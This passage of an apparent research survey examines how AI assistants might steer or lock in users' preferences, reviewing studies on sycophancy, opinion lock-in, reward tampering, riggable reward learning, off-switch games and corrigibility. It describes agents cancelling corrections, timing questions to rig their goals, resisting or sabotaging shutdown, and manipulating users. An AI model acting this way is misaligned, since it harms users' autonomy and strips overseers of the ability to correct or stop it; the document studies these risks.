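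If approval ratings favour such conversations, training a chatbot on those ratings could make it more likely to produce them. Sharma and colleagues tested part of this with a preference model (also called a reward model). They wrote 360 prompts that invited Claude to take over a user's judgement, sampled 32 answers to each, and had the preference model pick the best from increasingly large sets. If the model favoured answers that took over, their share of its picks should have risen as the sets grew, but the share did not change substantially.

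This preference model neither pushed Claude towards the behaviour that Williams and colleagues produced nor discouraged it. The test covered only single answers, so it would miss a strategy that takes months to work, such as soothing Alice's worries about her health until she no longer asks for help with her diet.

### Experiments on what people choose afterwards

Researchers can test whether using AI changes what people want by assigning people to different experiences and comparing their later choices. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments of this kind. Participants recalled a recent emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or a human stranger. The researchers then randomly assigned them a partner for a five-minute text conversation. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus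 4.6 in the other, and the combined analysis included 944 people.

After the conversation, 70.1 per cent of those who had talked to an AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5 per cent of those who had talked to a person. The sample sizes in the paper imply that beforehand about 68 per cent of the AI group and 62 per cent of the human group had wanted an AI. Most of the gap therefore came from the human group, where the preference for AI fell by about 17 percentage points after the conversation with a stranger. It rose by about two points in the AI group. The experiments show that a short conversation can change whom people want to talk to, but they give little reason to think that talking to an AI strongly increases the preference for AI.

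The change may also be in what people believe. After talking to the AI, people rated its emotional support about one point higher than they had expected to. They may want the same kind of support as before and have learned where to get it, much as Alice would learn from a second doctor that her diet was never the problem. The researchers asked about future choices right after the conversation, so the effect may not last.

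Shi and colleagues looked for a longer-lasting effect in a 28-day study with OpenAI. They asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day and randomly assigned them personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. Preferences for discussing personal matters shifted towards AI and away from humans, but only when the conversations turned personal. Everyone in the study used ChatGPT, so there was no comparison group of people who didn't.

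A separate report by Fang and colleagues covers other outcomes of what appears to be the same trial. As *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) points out, the assigned conditions had no significant effect on those outcomes. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but they may have used it more because they were having a bad month.

Alice's assistant also remembers her, which might increase its influence. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, tested this with 992 people who sought relationship advice from a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot received summaries of earlier conversations, another's received a profile based on a survey, and a third group's had no personal information. How close participants felt to the chatbot, and how competent and useful they found it, depended more on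 repeated use than on personalisation. Personalisation did affect how they sought advice and shared information. Akbulut and colleagues randomised only the personalisation, so they can't say how participants would have changed over the five days without a chatbot.

A chatbot's manner may affect users more than its memory does. Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy, and training on human feedback can encourage it. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports the effect in its title, based on a controlled study with 12 sessions over three weeks. The study comes closer to testing how training on human feedback might affect people, because it varies a behaviour that such training can produce. But people can find human interaction less satisfying without any change in what they want from it.

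### Entrenchment in a population

Entrenchment can happen to a population or to one person, and either can happen without the other. If everyone in a town gives up their favourite dish for the same new one, the town's tastes become less diverse, even though every resident has changed. The town's tastes stay as varied as before if an assistant keeps every resident eating their old favourite, but each resident's preference is then entrenched.

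In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) studied how opinions become entrenched in populations. People tell a language model what they think, and developers train the next version on data that includes those opinions. The new version repeats the opinions, and users take this as independent confirmation. They become more confident and express the opinions again, so the same evidence gets counted repeatedly.

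Their mathematical model has one AI and $N-1$ people, all trying to estimate the same unknown quantity. Each person makes noisy observations of their own and also listens to the AI, which learns only from what people report. Let $\lambda_1$ be the weight that the AI gives to each person's stated confidence, and $\lambda_2$ the weight that each person gives to the AI's. The group is certain to settle on a wrong answer if

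$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2 > 1$$

and otherwise it eventually finds the right one. With 100 people, both weights need only be slightly above 0.1.

For Alice and her assistant, $N-1$ is 1, so the product of the two weights must exceed 1 for them to become confidently wrong. A weight above 1 means trusting the other's reports more than one's own evidence, which is how an assistant should treat what Alice says about her wishes. If it gave her reports a weight of 2, she would only have to give its reports a weight slightly above a half to pass that threshold. The model assumes that the right answer never changes, so it can show how Alice and her assistant might convince each other of something false, but not what happens when she changes her mind.

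Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with 100 agents played by GPT-4.1 Nano. In each round, an "authority" played by the same model read all the agents' opinions on a topic taken from an online debating forum and told them its combined view. The agents then updated their opinions. On all four topics, the population became entrenched, with opinions close together near one extreme, partly because some agents had switched sides. Because the agents were instructed to trust the authority, the simulation shows what the loop can do given that trust, but doesn't measure how much people trust a chatbot.

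For real usage, they analysed WildChat, a year of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 people and ChatGPT models on a third-party website. They extracted about 5.4 million concepts from the conversations and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts on nearby branches. They then measured how diverse the concepts in users' messages were:

$$D = \frac{\log |T| - \log \mathbb{E}\big[\,|T|/|T_{uv}|\,\big]}{\log |T|}$$

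Here $|T|$ is the number of concepts in the whole tree, and $|T_{uv}|$ is the number in the smallest branch containing two randomly chosen concepts from the messages. The score is 1 if the concepts are all unrelated and 0 if they are identical. If the tree had a million concepts and the smallest branch containing the two chosen concepts always had 1,000, the score would be 0.5.

The main analysis used only concepts related to morality, politics or religion. The diversity of these concepts fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5 Turbo. If the feedback loop matters, the trend should turn downwards when the website switches to a version trained on newer human data. It did at all three switches that could be tested. Another analysis covered the most active 1 per cent of users and adjusted for differences between individuals. All six versions gave downward estimates,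 but only two were statistically significant, and the main one was not ($p = 0.07$).

Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence. A new version of a model may differ in abilities and style as well as training data, so people may start using it for different things. The measure also tracks the subjects people raise rather than their views on them. Someone who stops discussing religion with ChatGPT scores as less diverse even if their beliefs are changing faster than before.

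In *The social consequences of AI delegation*, Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026) argue that the loop can begin before anyone collects training data. They define delegation as adopting an AI's recommendation in an important decision with little checking or thought. If people delegate widely, their choices partly reflect the AI's advice, and a model trained on those choices will learn the influence of earlier models as if it were human preference. Developers can remove AI-written text from training data, but they can't recover the choices people would have made without the advice.

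The same thing could happen within one household. Alice's assistant might suggest a dinner, which she accepts because she is busy. If the assistant records her acceptance as a preference, its next suggestion will be based partly on its own earlier advice. How often people delegate in this sense is unclear. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno acknowledge that most studies measure intentions, willingness or self-reported use. They also expect personalised systems and distrust of algorithms to limit how alike people become.

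### Entrenchment in one person

The evidence on individuals comes mostly from tests of assistants' memories. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether remembering a user's past remarks makes an assistant more sycophantic, by running seven memory systems with two language models on simulated conversations. In one task, the user had earlier made a remark that pointed to the wrong answer to a factual question, for example that their school taught them the Great Wall is visible from space. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 18.7 per cent of answers matched the misleading remark when the model had no memory of it, compared with between 32 and 43 per cent when it used the memory systems.

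Another task tested whether the assistant followed a preference that the user had since changed. DeepSeek-V4-Flash relied on the old preference 16.3 per cent of the time when it could read the full conversation, and between 22 and 49 per cent of the time with the seven memory systems. The smaller Qwen3-8B did so 56.2 per cent of the time with the full conversation, and only four of the seven systems increased that rate. Memory systems can lead an assistant to follow outdated preferences, but their effect depends on the model.

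Models often answered incorrectly even when the new preference had been found. One system, A-Mem, retrieved both the old and the new preference for Qwen3-8B in 98.6 per cent of cases, but the model answered correctly in only 24 per cent of those. Xiang and colleagues told DeepSeek-V4-Flash to use memories with caution. This helped when a memory conflicted with other evidence, but lowered scores by 13 to 21 points on tasks where the model was supposed to use the user's preferences. Asking the model "Are you sure?" was worse, lowering average scores by 10 to 28 points.

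All of these users are simulated, so the test shows that assistants may keep acting on a preference after the user has dropped it, but not whether this brings the preference back. If Alice's assistant keeps ordering salads after she has stopped wanting them, she may complain, or she may get used to them again and conclude that she has always liked salad. Only the second outcome would be lock-in, and a benchmark without real people can't measure how often it happens.

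### Testing the effect of optimisation

None of these studies shows that training an assistant for approval changes what real people want. Williams and colleagues varied the training but used simulated people. Shi and colleagues changed real people's choices, but with chatbots not trained on those people's reactions. The Claude and WildChat analyses cover real use at scale, but they show only associations, which other causes could explain.

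*Long-term Measurements* (2026) notes that randomised trials typically last only weeks and that people behave differently when they know someone is recording them. Field studies can follow larger groups for longer, but they can't support causal claims.

A better test would randomise the training objective. Researchers could give one group an assistant that keeps learning from its users' approval and another group an otherwise identical assistant that doesn't. A third group would use no assistant, to estimate how people's preferences would have developed anyway (the inaction baseline). Interviewers rather than the assistant would ask everyone about their preferences several times before, during and after the trial. If the first group's preferences moved further than the second's towards wishes that are easier to satisfy, the training would be steering them. If people in the first group changed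 their minds less often than those in either other group, the training would be making their preferences more fixed.

Lock-in would be especially hard to detect because it means that a preference doesn't change when it otherwise would have. Suppose one person in five would normally change a given preference within a year. If an assistant halved that rate, researchers would need about 200 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. If it reduced the rate by a quarter, they would need about 900. Akbulut and colleagues studied about 330 people per group for five days.

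Qiu and colleagues think that AI companies are well placed to run randomised studies because they already have the users and the data. They suggest that outside researchers could use a browser extension that alters a chatbot's replies. With it, researchers could make the replies more or less flattering and measure how people respond over time. But because the researchers would choose the flattery themselves, they couldn't learn whether training for approval would have produced it.

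## Why an agent may resist or bias revisions of its own estimate

Even an assistant that has no effect on what Alice wants can interfere with how it learns what she wants. It might cancel a conversation in which she would correct it, or question her when she is most likely to give a convenient answer. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) calls this reward tampering, which means that an agent influences the process that determines its reward in a way its designers didn't intend.

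In one example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds towards a goal on a small grid. The user wants diamonds, but the reward function initially rewards rocks. The user corrects the reward function if the agent walks past. The agent can also step on two tiles, one for rocks and one for diamonds, that switch the reward for that object between plus and minus one. An ordinary reinforcement learner, which maximises whatever reward it will receive, makes both rewards positive and collects everything. Alice's assistant could do the equivalent by changing its record to "Alice is happy with whatever arrives".

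That trick stops working if the agent judges every plan by its current reward function. Whether it accepts corrections then depends on how it plans. Suppose Alice's assistant gets 1 point for each week it refuses to order her burgers and −1 for each week it orders them. Tomorrow, with 50 weeks of the year left, she will review its instructions, and there is a 30 per cent chance that she will drop the restriction. An assistant that foresees ordering burgers after such a change expects 35 − 15 = 20 points if the review goes ahead and 50 if it doesn't, so it has a reason to cancel the review. An assistant that plans as if its current reward function will govern all its later choices expects 50 points whether or not the review happens, so it has no reason to interfere.

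In the grid, too, an agent that foresees the correction avoids the user and gathers rocks, while one that ignores it walks past the user and ends up gathering diamonds, as intended.

But ignoring revisions leads to inconsistent plans. For example, the assistant may pay for a year of salad boxes the day before the review, then cancel them at a loss the day after. It also has no reason to seek corrections, so it would skip the review if that saved a few minutes.

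Everitt and colleagues think the choice between these designs depends on whether it is more important to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it. In her first instruction, Alice asked for protection, but an assistant that blocks revisions to guard against her lapses will also block a real change of mind. Developers might make this choice unknowingly when they pick a learning algorithm. SARSA values an action by what the agent will do next, and earlier analyses suggest that some versions of it take revisions into account. Q-learning values an action as if the agent will next do whatever its current estimates rate best, so it may naturally ignore revisions.

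These results assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's choices. This assumption would be false if Alice could read the record and stopped asking for burgers whenever she saw "no fast food" in it. Even an assistant that ignored future revisions would then have a reason to keep that line.

### Choosing when to ask

An agent could instead treat each correction as evidence about a reward function it doesn't yet know. It would have no current goal to protect, and it would wait for the review before buying the salad boxes. But it might still gain by biasing the evidence. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines two properties that limit such bias.

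Let a history $h$ be everything the agent has done and observed by the end of its task. A learning process $\rho$ assigns a probability to each reward function $R$, given the history. Averaging the reward functions with those probabilities gives $e_\rho(h)$. The process is unriggable if

$$\sum_h P(h \mid h_m, \pi, \xi)\, e_\rho(h)$$

is the same for every policy $\pi$, whatever has already happened ($h_m$). Here $\xi$ is the agent's prior belief about its environment. In other words, no policy can shift the reward function that the agent expects to learn.

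The process is uninfluenceable if

$$P(R \mid h, \rho) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h, \xi)$$

where $\mu$ ranges over possible environments and $\eta$ gives the probability of each reward function being the right one in each environment. The agent's actions can help it find out which environment it is in, but they can't change which reward function is right there.

Suppose the assistant will ask Alice once whether to keep her on the diet or order whatever she fancies, and will treat her answer as final. It can ask in the morning, or in the evening when she is tired. Ordering what she fancies earns it 10 points, but the diet is harder to manage and earns it 1. (The structure and the points come from Armstrong and colleagues' example of a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor.)

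If Alice would give the same answer at both times, the process is uninfluenceable, and the assistant just learns her answer. If she would choose the diet in the morning and takeaways in the evening, the process is riggable, because the assistant chooses its own goal by choosing when to ask. It asks in the evening and earns 10 points. It would do so even if it lost a point by waiting under either goal, because it would still earn 9 points instead of 1.

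A process can also be unriggable but influenceable. Suppose Alice's morning and evening answers are independent, and each is equally likely to be the diet or takeaways. The assistant then considers the two goals equally likely before it asks, whatever time it chooses. But on a day when the two answers would differ, asking in the morning would make it certain of one goal and asking in the evening would make it certain of the other, though no single fact about Alice could justify both conclusions.

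Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because an agent can't expect its beliefs about a fixed fact to move in a particular direction. Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. If the set of possible environments is large enough, then for any unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one that gives the same average reward function after every history, so the same policies are best under both. But the fixed fact behind the uninfluenceable process can be very artificial. In the example with independent answers, if Alice would choose the diet both times, her "true" reward function would be 1.5 times the diet reward function minus 0.5 times the takeaway reward function.

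An agent can still gain by manipulating an unriggable process. In another example from the same paper, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent earns a point if its side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards so that it earns the point if its side loses. Either way, it has an even chance of being rewarded for a win by white or by black, so the process is unriggable. The agent makes the swap because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

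Armstrong and colleagues also trained simple agents on a grid version of the career example, in which the agent lost 0.1 points per step. When the mother was sure to say "banker", the agent still walked over to ask her, and finished with 9.5 points instead of 9.9. When both parents were sure to say "doctor", it asked neither. Its learning rule treated the two careers as equally likely until it asked, so it valued going straight for the banker's money at 4.9 points. Under the correct reward function, it earned −0.1 points, while an agent that acted on the known answer earned 0.9. Alice's assistant could do the same if only an actual reply from her counted as an update. It might correctly predict that she would tell it to stop ordering takeaways, and score higher by never asking.

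An uninfluenceable process removes these incentives, but the agent still benefits from learning more about a person's preferences. Everitt and colleagues point out that the agent might therefore question the person forcefully.

### When the agent can change the answer

Learning can be uninfluenceable even when preferences drift. If Alice's tastes would change in the same way whatever the assistant did, it could learn about the whole sequence of her preferences without being able to alter it. But if its actions affect that sequence, what she will want next year depends on whether the assistant soothes her, nags her or leaves her alone. The assistant then has no independent fact to learn until someone chooses which of these cases defines her preferences.

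Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with a reward function written on paper in an envelope. If the agent must follow what someone wrote an hour ago, it can't influence the answer. If it must follow whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write its own reward function and put it inside. If it must follow what the envelope would have contained in an hour had nobody switched the agent on, it again can't influence the answer, because its own note isn't evidence of what would have been there otherwise.

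An assistant that follows the old envelope serves the wishes Alice had when she first gave her instruction, even after she has outgrown them. Following the future envelope gives it a reason to steer her towards wishes that are easy to satisfy. The remaining instruction is to follow the inaction baseline, which is what she would have wanted without the assistant. This prevents manipulation but excludes good changes. If the assistant truthfully tells her that a second doctor has found her diet unnecessary, she may drop it. An assistant using the baseline might keep her on the diet, because she would never have heard the news without its help. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that such an agent may ignore a real correction if the person wouldn't have made it under the baseline.

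In the grid experiment, the researchers chose a baseline in which the agent goes to the mother, so her answer counts as correct. When the parents' answers were independent, an agent without that rule asked the father because he was closer. It expected to earn 5.2 points but earned only 2.45 by the mother's standard. The choice of the mother can't be justified mathematically, and neither can a choice among Alice's past, present, future and hypothetical wishes.

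Designers may also choose the wrong reference point and need to correct it later. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process that people can modify while it is running will almost certainly be riggable. Everitt and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the agent learns about the person's wishes in an uninfluenceable way but plans as if nobody will change the learning process. It then has no reason to stop anyone from changing it. Someone could then repair the assistant's method, but Alice would still need to know that it was going wrong.

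### What a veto is worth

Uncertainty can also give an agent a reason to accept correction. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that can act, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let a person veto it. As in other assistance games, the robot is unsure how much its plan is worth to the person.

Suppose Alice's assistant is about to renew her diet plan for a month. With probability $p$, she still wants the plan and renewing it is worth 10 to her. Otherwise, renewing it is worth −10. Doing nothing is worth 0. Renewing without asking therefore has an expected value of

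$$10p - 10(1-p) = 20p - 10$$

If the assistant lets her decide, and she vetoes the renewal exactly when it would be bad for her, the expected value is $10p$. The veto therefore adds

$$10p - (20p - 10) = 10(1-p)$$

This is the gain when $p$ is at least one half. Below that, the assistant's best alternative is to do nothing, and letting Alice decide adds $10p$. In either case, the assistant has no reason to disable the veto, and it has a reason to keep it as long as it has any doubt about what she wants. But the value of the veto falls to zero as $p$ approaches 1.

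An assistant that assumes fixed preferences can reach a confidence very close to 1. In the weekly example, 20 consistent signals reduce its doubt to about one in a trillion, and the veto is worth a hundred-billionth of a point. If the assistant assumes a change rate of 5 per cent, its confidence never rises above about 0.98, so the veto is worth about 0.2 points immediately after a signal and about 0.7 a week later. After ten weeks without a signal, its confidence has fallen to 0.67 and the veto is worth 3.3 points.

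These figures assume that Alice always vetoes correctly. Suppose instead that she makes the wrong decision with probability $\varepsilon$, whether or not the renewal is good for her. The value of letting her decide is then

$$10p(1-\varepsilon) - 10(1-p)\varepsilon = 10(p-\varepsilon)$$

and the advantage over renewing without asking is $10(1-p-\varepsilon)$. When $p$ is above one half, the assistant therefore gains from deferring only if Alice is less likely to be wrong than it is. If her vetoes are no more reliable than her weekly signals, $\varepsilon$ is 0.2. After a long consistent run, the assistant with the 5 per cent change rate would then overrule her veto until she had given no signal for about five weeks. Allowing for drift preserves the value of a reliable veto, but it may not be enough to make the assistant defer to Alice when she is tired.

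Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider human error, though in their model people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. They accept that an agent shouldn't always defer to people. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the child switch it off.

*Human Control* (2023) gives conditions that together ensure an assistance-game agent shuts down when a vigilant person would request it. One is that the person requests a shutdown only when it is needed, and another is that the agent knows what the person has observed. Alice might violate the first by requesting a needless shutdown on a bad evening, and the second might fail if her doctor tells her something by phone that the agent doesn't know about.

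An assistant can also mistake a sensible veto for an error. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) considers people who must choose between two options they find incomparable. Alice might feel this way about her health and long dinners with friends, and choose differently on different days. An assistant that assumes she can always rank her options will interpret these reversals as irrational and have less reason to defer to her.

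Designers could make the assistant more deferential by exaggerating its uncertainty, but it would then be less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched what the evidence justified. Excess uncertainty reduced that value more when the robot had more actions to choose from. If the assistant assumed a 20 per cent change rate for Alice when the true rate is 5 per cent, the calculated value of her veto would rise, but the assistant would also abandon good information too quickly.

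### When the agent has nothing left to learn

Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes a dispute between two alignment organisations over assistance games. CHAI, Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley, favours them. MIRI, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, objects that an agent that defers only because it is uncertain will stop deferring once it has learned everything it can, a problem known as fully updated deference.

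One reply is that if the assistant knows what Alice wants, her veto can't improve its choices. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note an exception when she knows a fact about the world that the assistant doesn't. An agent that has finished learning and reached the wrong conclusion is a more serious problem.

Astral Codex Ten gives the example of an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour, and is unsure only about the colour. Alice's assistant might similarly be unsure only about which salads she likes. It would ask her about dressings, but no answer could persuade it to end the diet. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) proves a related result, that a robot will disobey an order, even the first it receives, if no preference it considers possible would make that order the best choice.

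Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows how a single error can make the off-switch result fail. In his example, there is a 10 per cent chance that a robot's reward function contains a sign error, so that it counts an outcome that loses the human 50 points as a gain. The outcome is harmful in half of all cases, so the robot causes the harm 5 per cent of the time, for an expected loss of 2.5 points. The human can gain at most 2 points, so using the robot isn't worthwhile. Adding a shutdown button doesn't help, because the faulty robot ignores it.

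A change rate of zero is also a modelling error if people's preferences do change. An assistant with that rate can conclude that Alice never wanted the diet, or that she still wants it and is having a lapse, but it gives zero probability to the correct explanation, which is that she used to want it and now doesn't.

Allowing for drift partly answers MIRI's objection, because an agent that expects preferences to change never finishes learning about them. But the agent can still resolve its doubts without deferring to the person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say their result may fail if the robot can also learn from something other than the person's veto. The robot might then disable its off switch, learn what it needs from that other source, and decide for itself.

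If the assistant can influence Alice, it could also remove its uncertainty by keeping her preference from changing. With $p$ at 0.93, letting her decide on each renewal is worth 9.3 points on average. If the assistant could ensure she always wanted the diet, each renewal would be worth 10. Unless it could offer her something equally good after a veto, it would score higher by preventing her preference from changing than by respecting her veto. So uncertainty about Alice's preference is not enough to make the assistant defer to her if it can change that preference.

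Another approach is to make obedience independent of what the agent has learned. In Carey's example, hard-coding the robot to obey the shutdown button raises the human's expected score to 0.9 points. The benefit disappears if the robot can avoid situations where the human could press the button. Carey also considers giving the robot as much reward for shutting down as it would have earned by continuing. This removes its reason to resist the button, but even a trivial reward for avoiding the button would lead the robot to avoid it.

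Benavoli and colleagues propose giving the shutdown instruction lexical priority, so that no gain on the task can outweigh it. They cite an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which several language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Most models were more likely to resist when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which usually takes precedence, than in the user's message. Putting an instruction in the system prompt evidently doesn't give it lexical priority.

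A reliable stop command would let Alice switch off the assistant and order the burger herself, so the assistant wouldn't have to place an order she had told it to refuse. But this wouldn't settle what she really wants. When she switched the assistant back on, it would still have to decide whether to record her order as a lapse or a change of mind.

### Assistance games with changing preferences

Most of this work, including some from 2026, still assumes a fixed goal. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, a person and a robot take turns building one of two shapes from blocks. An ordinary goal-inferring robot interprets each move as if the person were building alone. If it starts more than two-thirds confident in the wrong shape, the person may have no move that prevents the robot from completing that shape. If the robot instead assumes that the person is choosing moves to inform it, it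 can identify the right shape after one move, whatever it believed before.

This corrects a bad initial estimate, provided the goal stays the same. But the robot becomes virtually certain of the goal after one move, so by the earlier formula it would assign almost no value to a later veto. If the person then decided to build the other shape, the robot's model could not represent the change.

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) leaves further questions about repeated interactions for future research. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies repeated assistance games in which the person's preference can change every round. The person acts first, and the assistant sees only that action before it responds.

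The paper gives learning algorithms for the person and the assistant. The person's policy maps preferences to actions, and the assistant's maps those actions to responses. Over many rounds, the algorithms guarantee an average reward approaching at least $1-1/e$, or about 63 per cent, of what the best fixed pair of policies, chosen in hindsight, would have earned. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher percentage unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false.

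Apart from logarithmic factors, the remaining shortfall per round shrinks as $T^{-1/4}$ after $T$ rounds, so halving it takes 16 times as many rounds. If the person and the assistant start with a shared code that links sequences of the person's actions to the assistant's policies, halving the shortfall takes only four times as many rounds.

These guarantees require Alice to follow the algorithm for the human player. They also require the assistant to observe the true reward after each round, although it never sees the underlying preference. In practice, Alice might forget to say whether she enjoyed dinner, or her rating might reflect a bad day at work.

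The model also assumes that the whole sequence of preferences is fixed before the first round. Alice can stop liking salad in March, but not because the assistant ordered it every day in February. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that there are fundamental limits to learning optimal assistance if an adversary can choose each new preference in response to earlier rounds. Alice's tastes aren't adversarial, so better guarantees may be possible under a realistic model of how the assistant's actions affect them. Such a model would still need a rule for judging an assistant that helped form the tastes it was serving.

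## Which of a person's preferences should judge the agent

Anyone judging an assistant that helped form Alice's tastes needs a rule for which of her preferences count, and from what time in her life. That rule is the standard of evaluation. Carroll and colleagues wrote eight possible standards as formulas in their Dynamic Reward MDP and tried them on small invented cases.

The most useful case is that of Bob, whose AI system can either leave him alone or show him conspiracy theories at each step. If it shows him the theories, he becomes a conspiracy theorist. If it leaves him alone, he stays his ordinary self or goes back to being it. The ordinary Bob gives 10 points to each step of being left alone and −100 to each step of conspiracy theories. The converted Bob gives −100 to being left alone and 100 to the theories. Each version of Bob applies his scores to every step, including those at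 which he would be the other version.

The standards closest to common practice each fail in at least one case. A system that scores each step by what Bob wants at that step (the real-time standard) will convert him if it has at least three steps, because converting him scores −100 + 100 + 100 over three steps, while leaving him alone scores 10 per step. A system that scores everything by his initial preferences leaves him alone if he starts out unconverted, but keeps him converted if he was already converted when they met. A myopic system, which looks only one step ahead and serves his current preferences, also keeps him converted in that case.

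### Hindsight, ideals and the undisturbed life

Let $R_\theta(t)$ be the score that a person in cognitive state $\theta$ gives to what happens at step $t$, and let $H$ be the number of steps. An agent that serves the person's final preferences maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_H}(t)\Big]$$

where $\theta_H$ is the state the person ends up in. This has some appeal because people often judge better afterwards. A child who hated piano practice may be glad of it at thirty. But one step is now enough to make converting Bob worthwhile, since the converted Bob gives that step 100 and the ordinary Bob would have given a quiet one only 10. The ordinary Bob's −100 never enters the sum. By this standard, the assistant that soothed Alice out of her worries did well, because she ended up satisfied. Carroll and colleagues see a small version of the same problem in RLHF, where an answer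 can win over the person who is about to judge it.

Another option is to pick one privileged set of preferences, $\theta^*$, and use it throughout:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta^*}(t)\Big]$$

For Alice, $\theta^*$ might be what she wants on a calm morning. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) is the most ambitious version of this idea. It would have an AI act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were. Yudkowsky proposed this for humanity as a whole, but it can also apply to one person.

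In Bob's case, the answer this standard gives depends on which Bob the designer chooses as $\theta^*$. If $\theta^*$ is the ordinary Bob, the system leaves him alone, and if it is the converted Bob, the system shows him conspiracy theories forever. Designers can't consult the ideal Alice either. They would have to remove every bias from the real Alice's answers, or put her in a state where she had none, and Carroll and colleagues expect neither to be possible. The philosopher Roderick Firth thought an ideal observer would also have to be omniscient.

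Even with a well-chosen $\theta^*$, an agent can destroy the preferences it is meant to serve. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he lives as a poet, he hates it and scores each further step at −10. An assistant that serves Derek's original preferences will therefore push him into a life that destroys his ambition, and then keep him there to satisfy the ambition he no longer has.

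The inaction baseline offers a yardstick that the agent can't alter. Under what Carroll and colleagues call natural shifts, the agent maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\sum_{\theta} P(\theta_t=\theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})\,R_\theta(t)\Big]$$

where $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of doing nothing. Suppose Alice, without an assistant, would have had a 40 per cent chance of giving up her diet by June. In June, the assistant then scores each dinner 60 per cent by the tastes of an Alice who kept the diet and 40 per cent by those of an Alice who dropped it. It has no reason to hold her to the diet for ever, and soothing her doesn't change the weights. Bob would have stayed his ordinary self, so the system leaves him alone.

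Derek still suffers under this standard, though. Without the assistant he would have kept dreaming of poetry, so the standard judges his life by the preferences he would have had then. When the assistant pushes him into poetry, his misery doesn't count because he would never have felt it otherwise. The standard can thus lead an agent to change someone's preferences, even though it judges the result by the preferences that person would have had if nobody had changed them.

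The next standard forbids the change itself. The agent serves the preferences the person has at each step, but only with policies that leave the development of those preferences exactly as it would have been:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad P(\theta_0,\dots,\theta_{H-1}\mid\pi)=P(\theta_0,\dots,\theta_{H-1}\mid\pi_{\text{noop}})$$

This constraint protects both Bob and Derek. It rules out lock-in as well as steering, so the therapy chatbot couldn't keep Charlie in his old outlook. But it requires exact equality, which almost any useful help would break. Alice's assistant couldn't even make her salads so good that she came to like them. In most of the examples that Carroll and colleagues worked through, doing nothing is the only optimal policy under this standard.

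### A veto for every self

The last standard, ParetoUD, permits influence if everyone the person could become would accept it. A policy $\pi$ is unambiguously desirable (the "UD") if

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_\theta(t)\Big]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{noop}}}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_\theta(t)\Big]\quad\text{for every reachable }\theta$$

A state is reachable if some policy of the agent could bring it about. Among the policies that pass, the agent picks one that it couldn't change to benefit one self without making another worse off. This doesn't require comparing scores between selves, because each self compares only two courses of events on its own scale.

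Now suppose Bob's system shows him conspiracy theories at $k$ of the $H$ steps. The ordinary Bob scores this at

$$10(H-k)-100k = 10H-110k$$

and scores inaction at $10H$. He therefore vetoes every policy in which $k$ is more than zero. The converted Bob scores the same policy at $200k-100H$ and would like $k$ to be as large as possible, but his enthusiasm doesn't help, because one veto is enough. Only inaction is left.

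Carroll and colleagues give a case in which ParetoUD does allow the assistant to influence someone. Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and the assistant can talk Taylor into either. The undecided Taylor, the Taylor who becomes a cook and the Taylor who becomes a teacher all agree that staying undecided is worst, so the assistant may push Taylor toward either career. But ParetoUD gives no basis for choosing between them, because the cook and the teacher each prefer their own career, and an arbitrary tie-break would decide which one Taylor ends up in. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a voting rule among the selves might do better.

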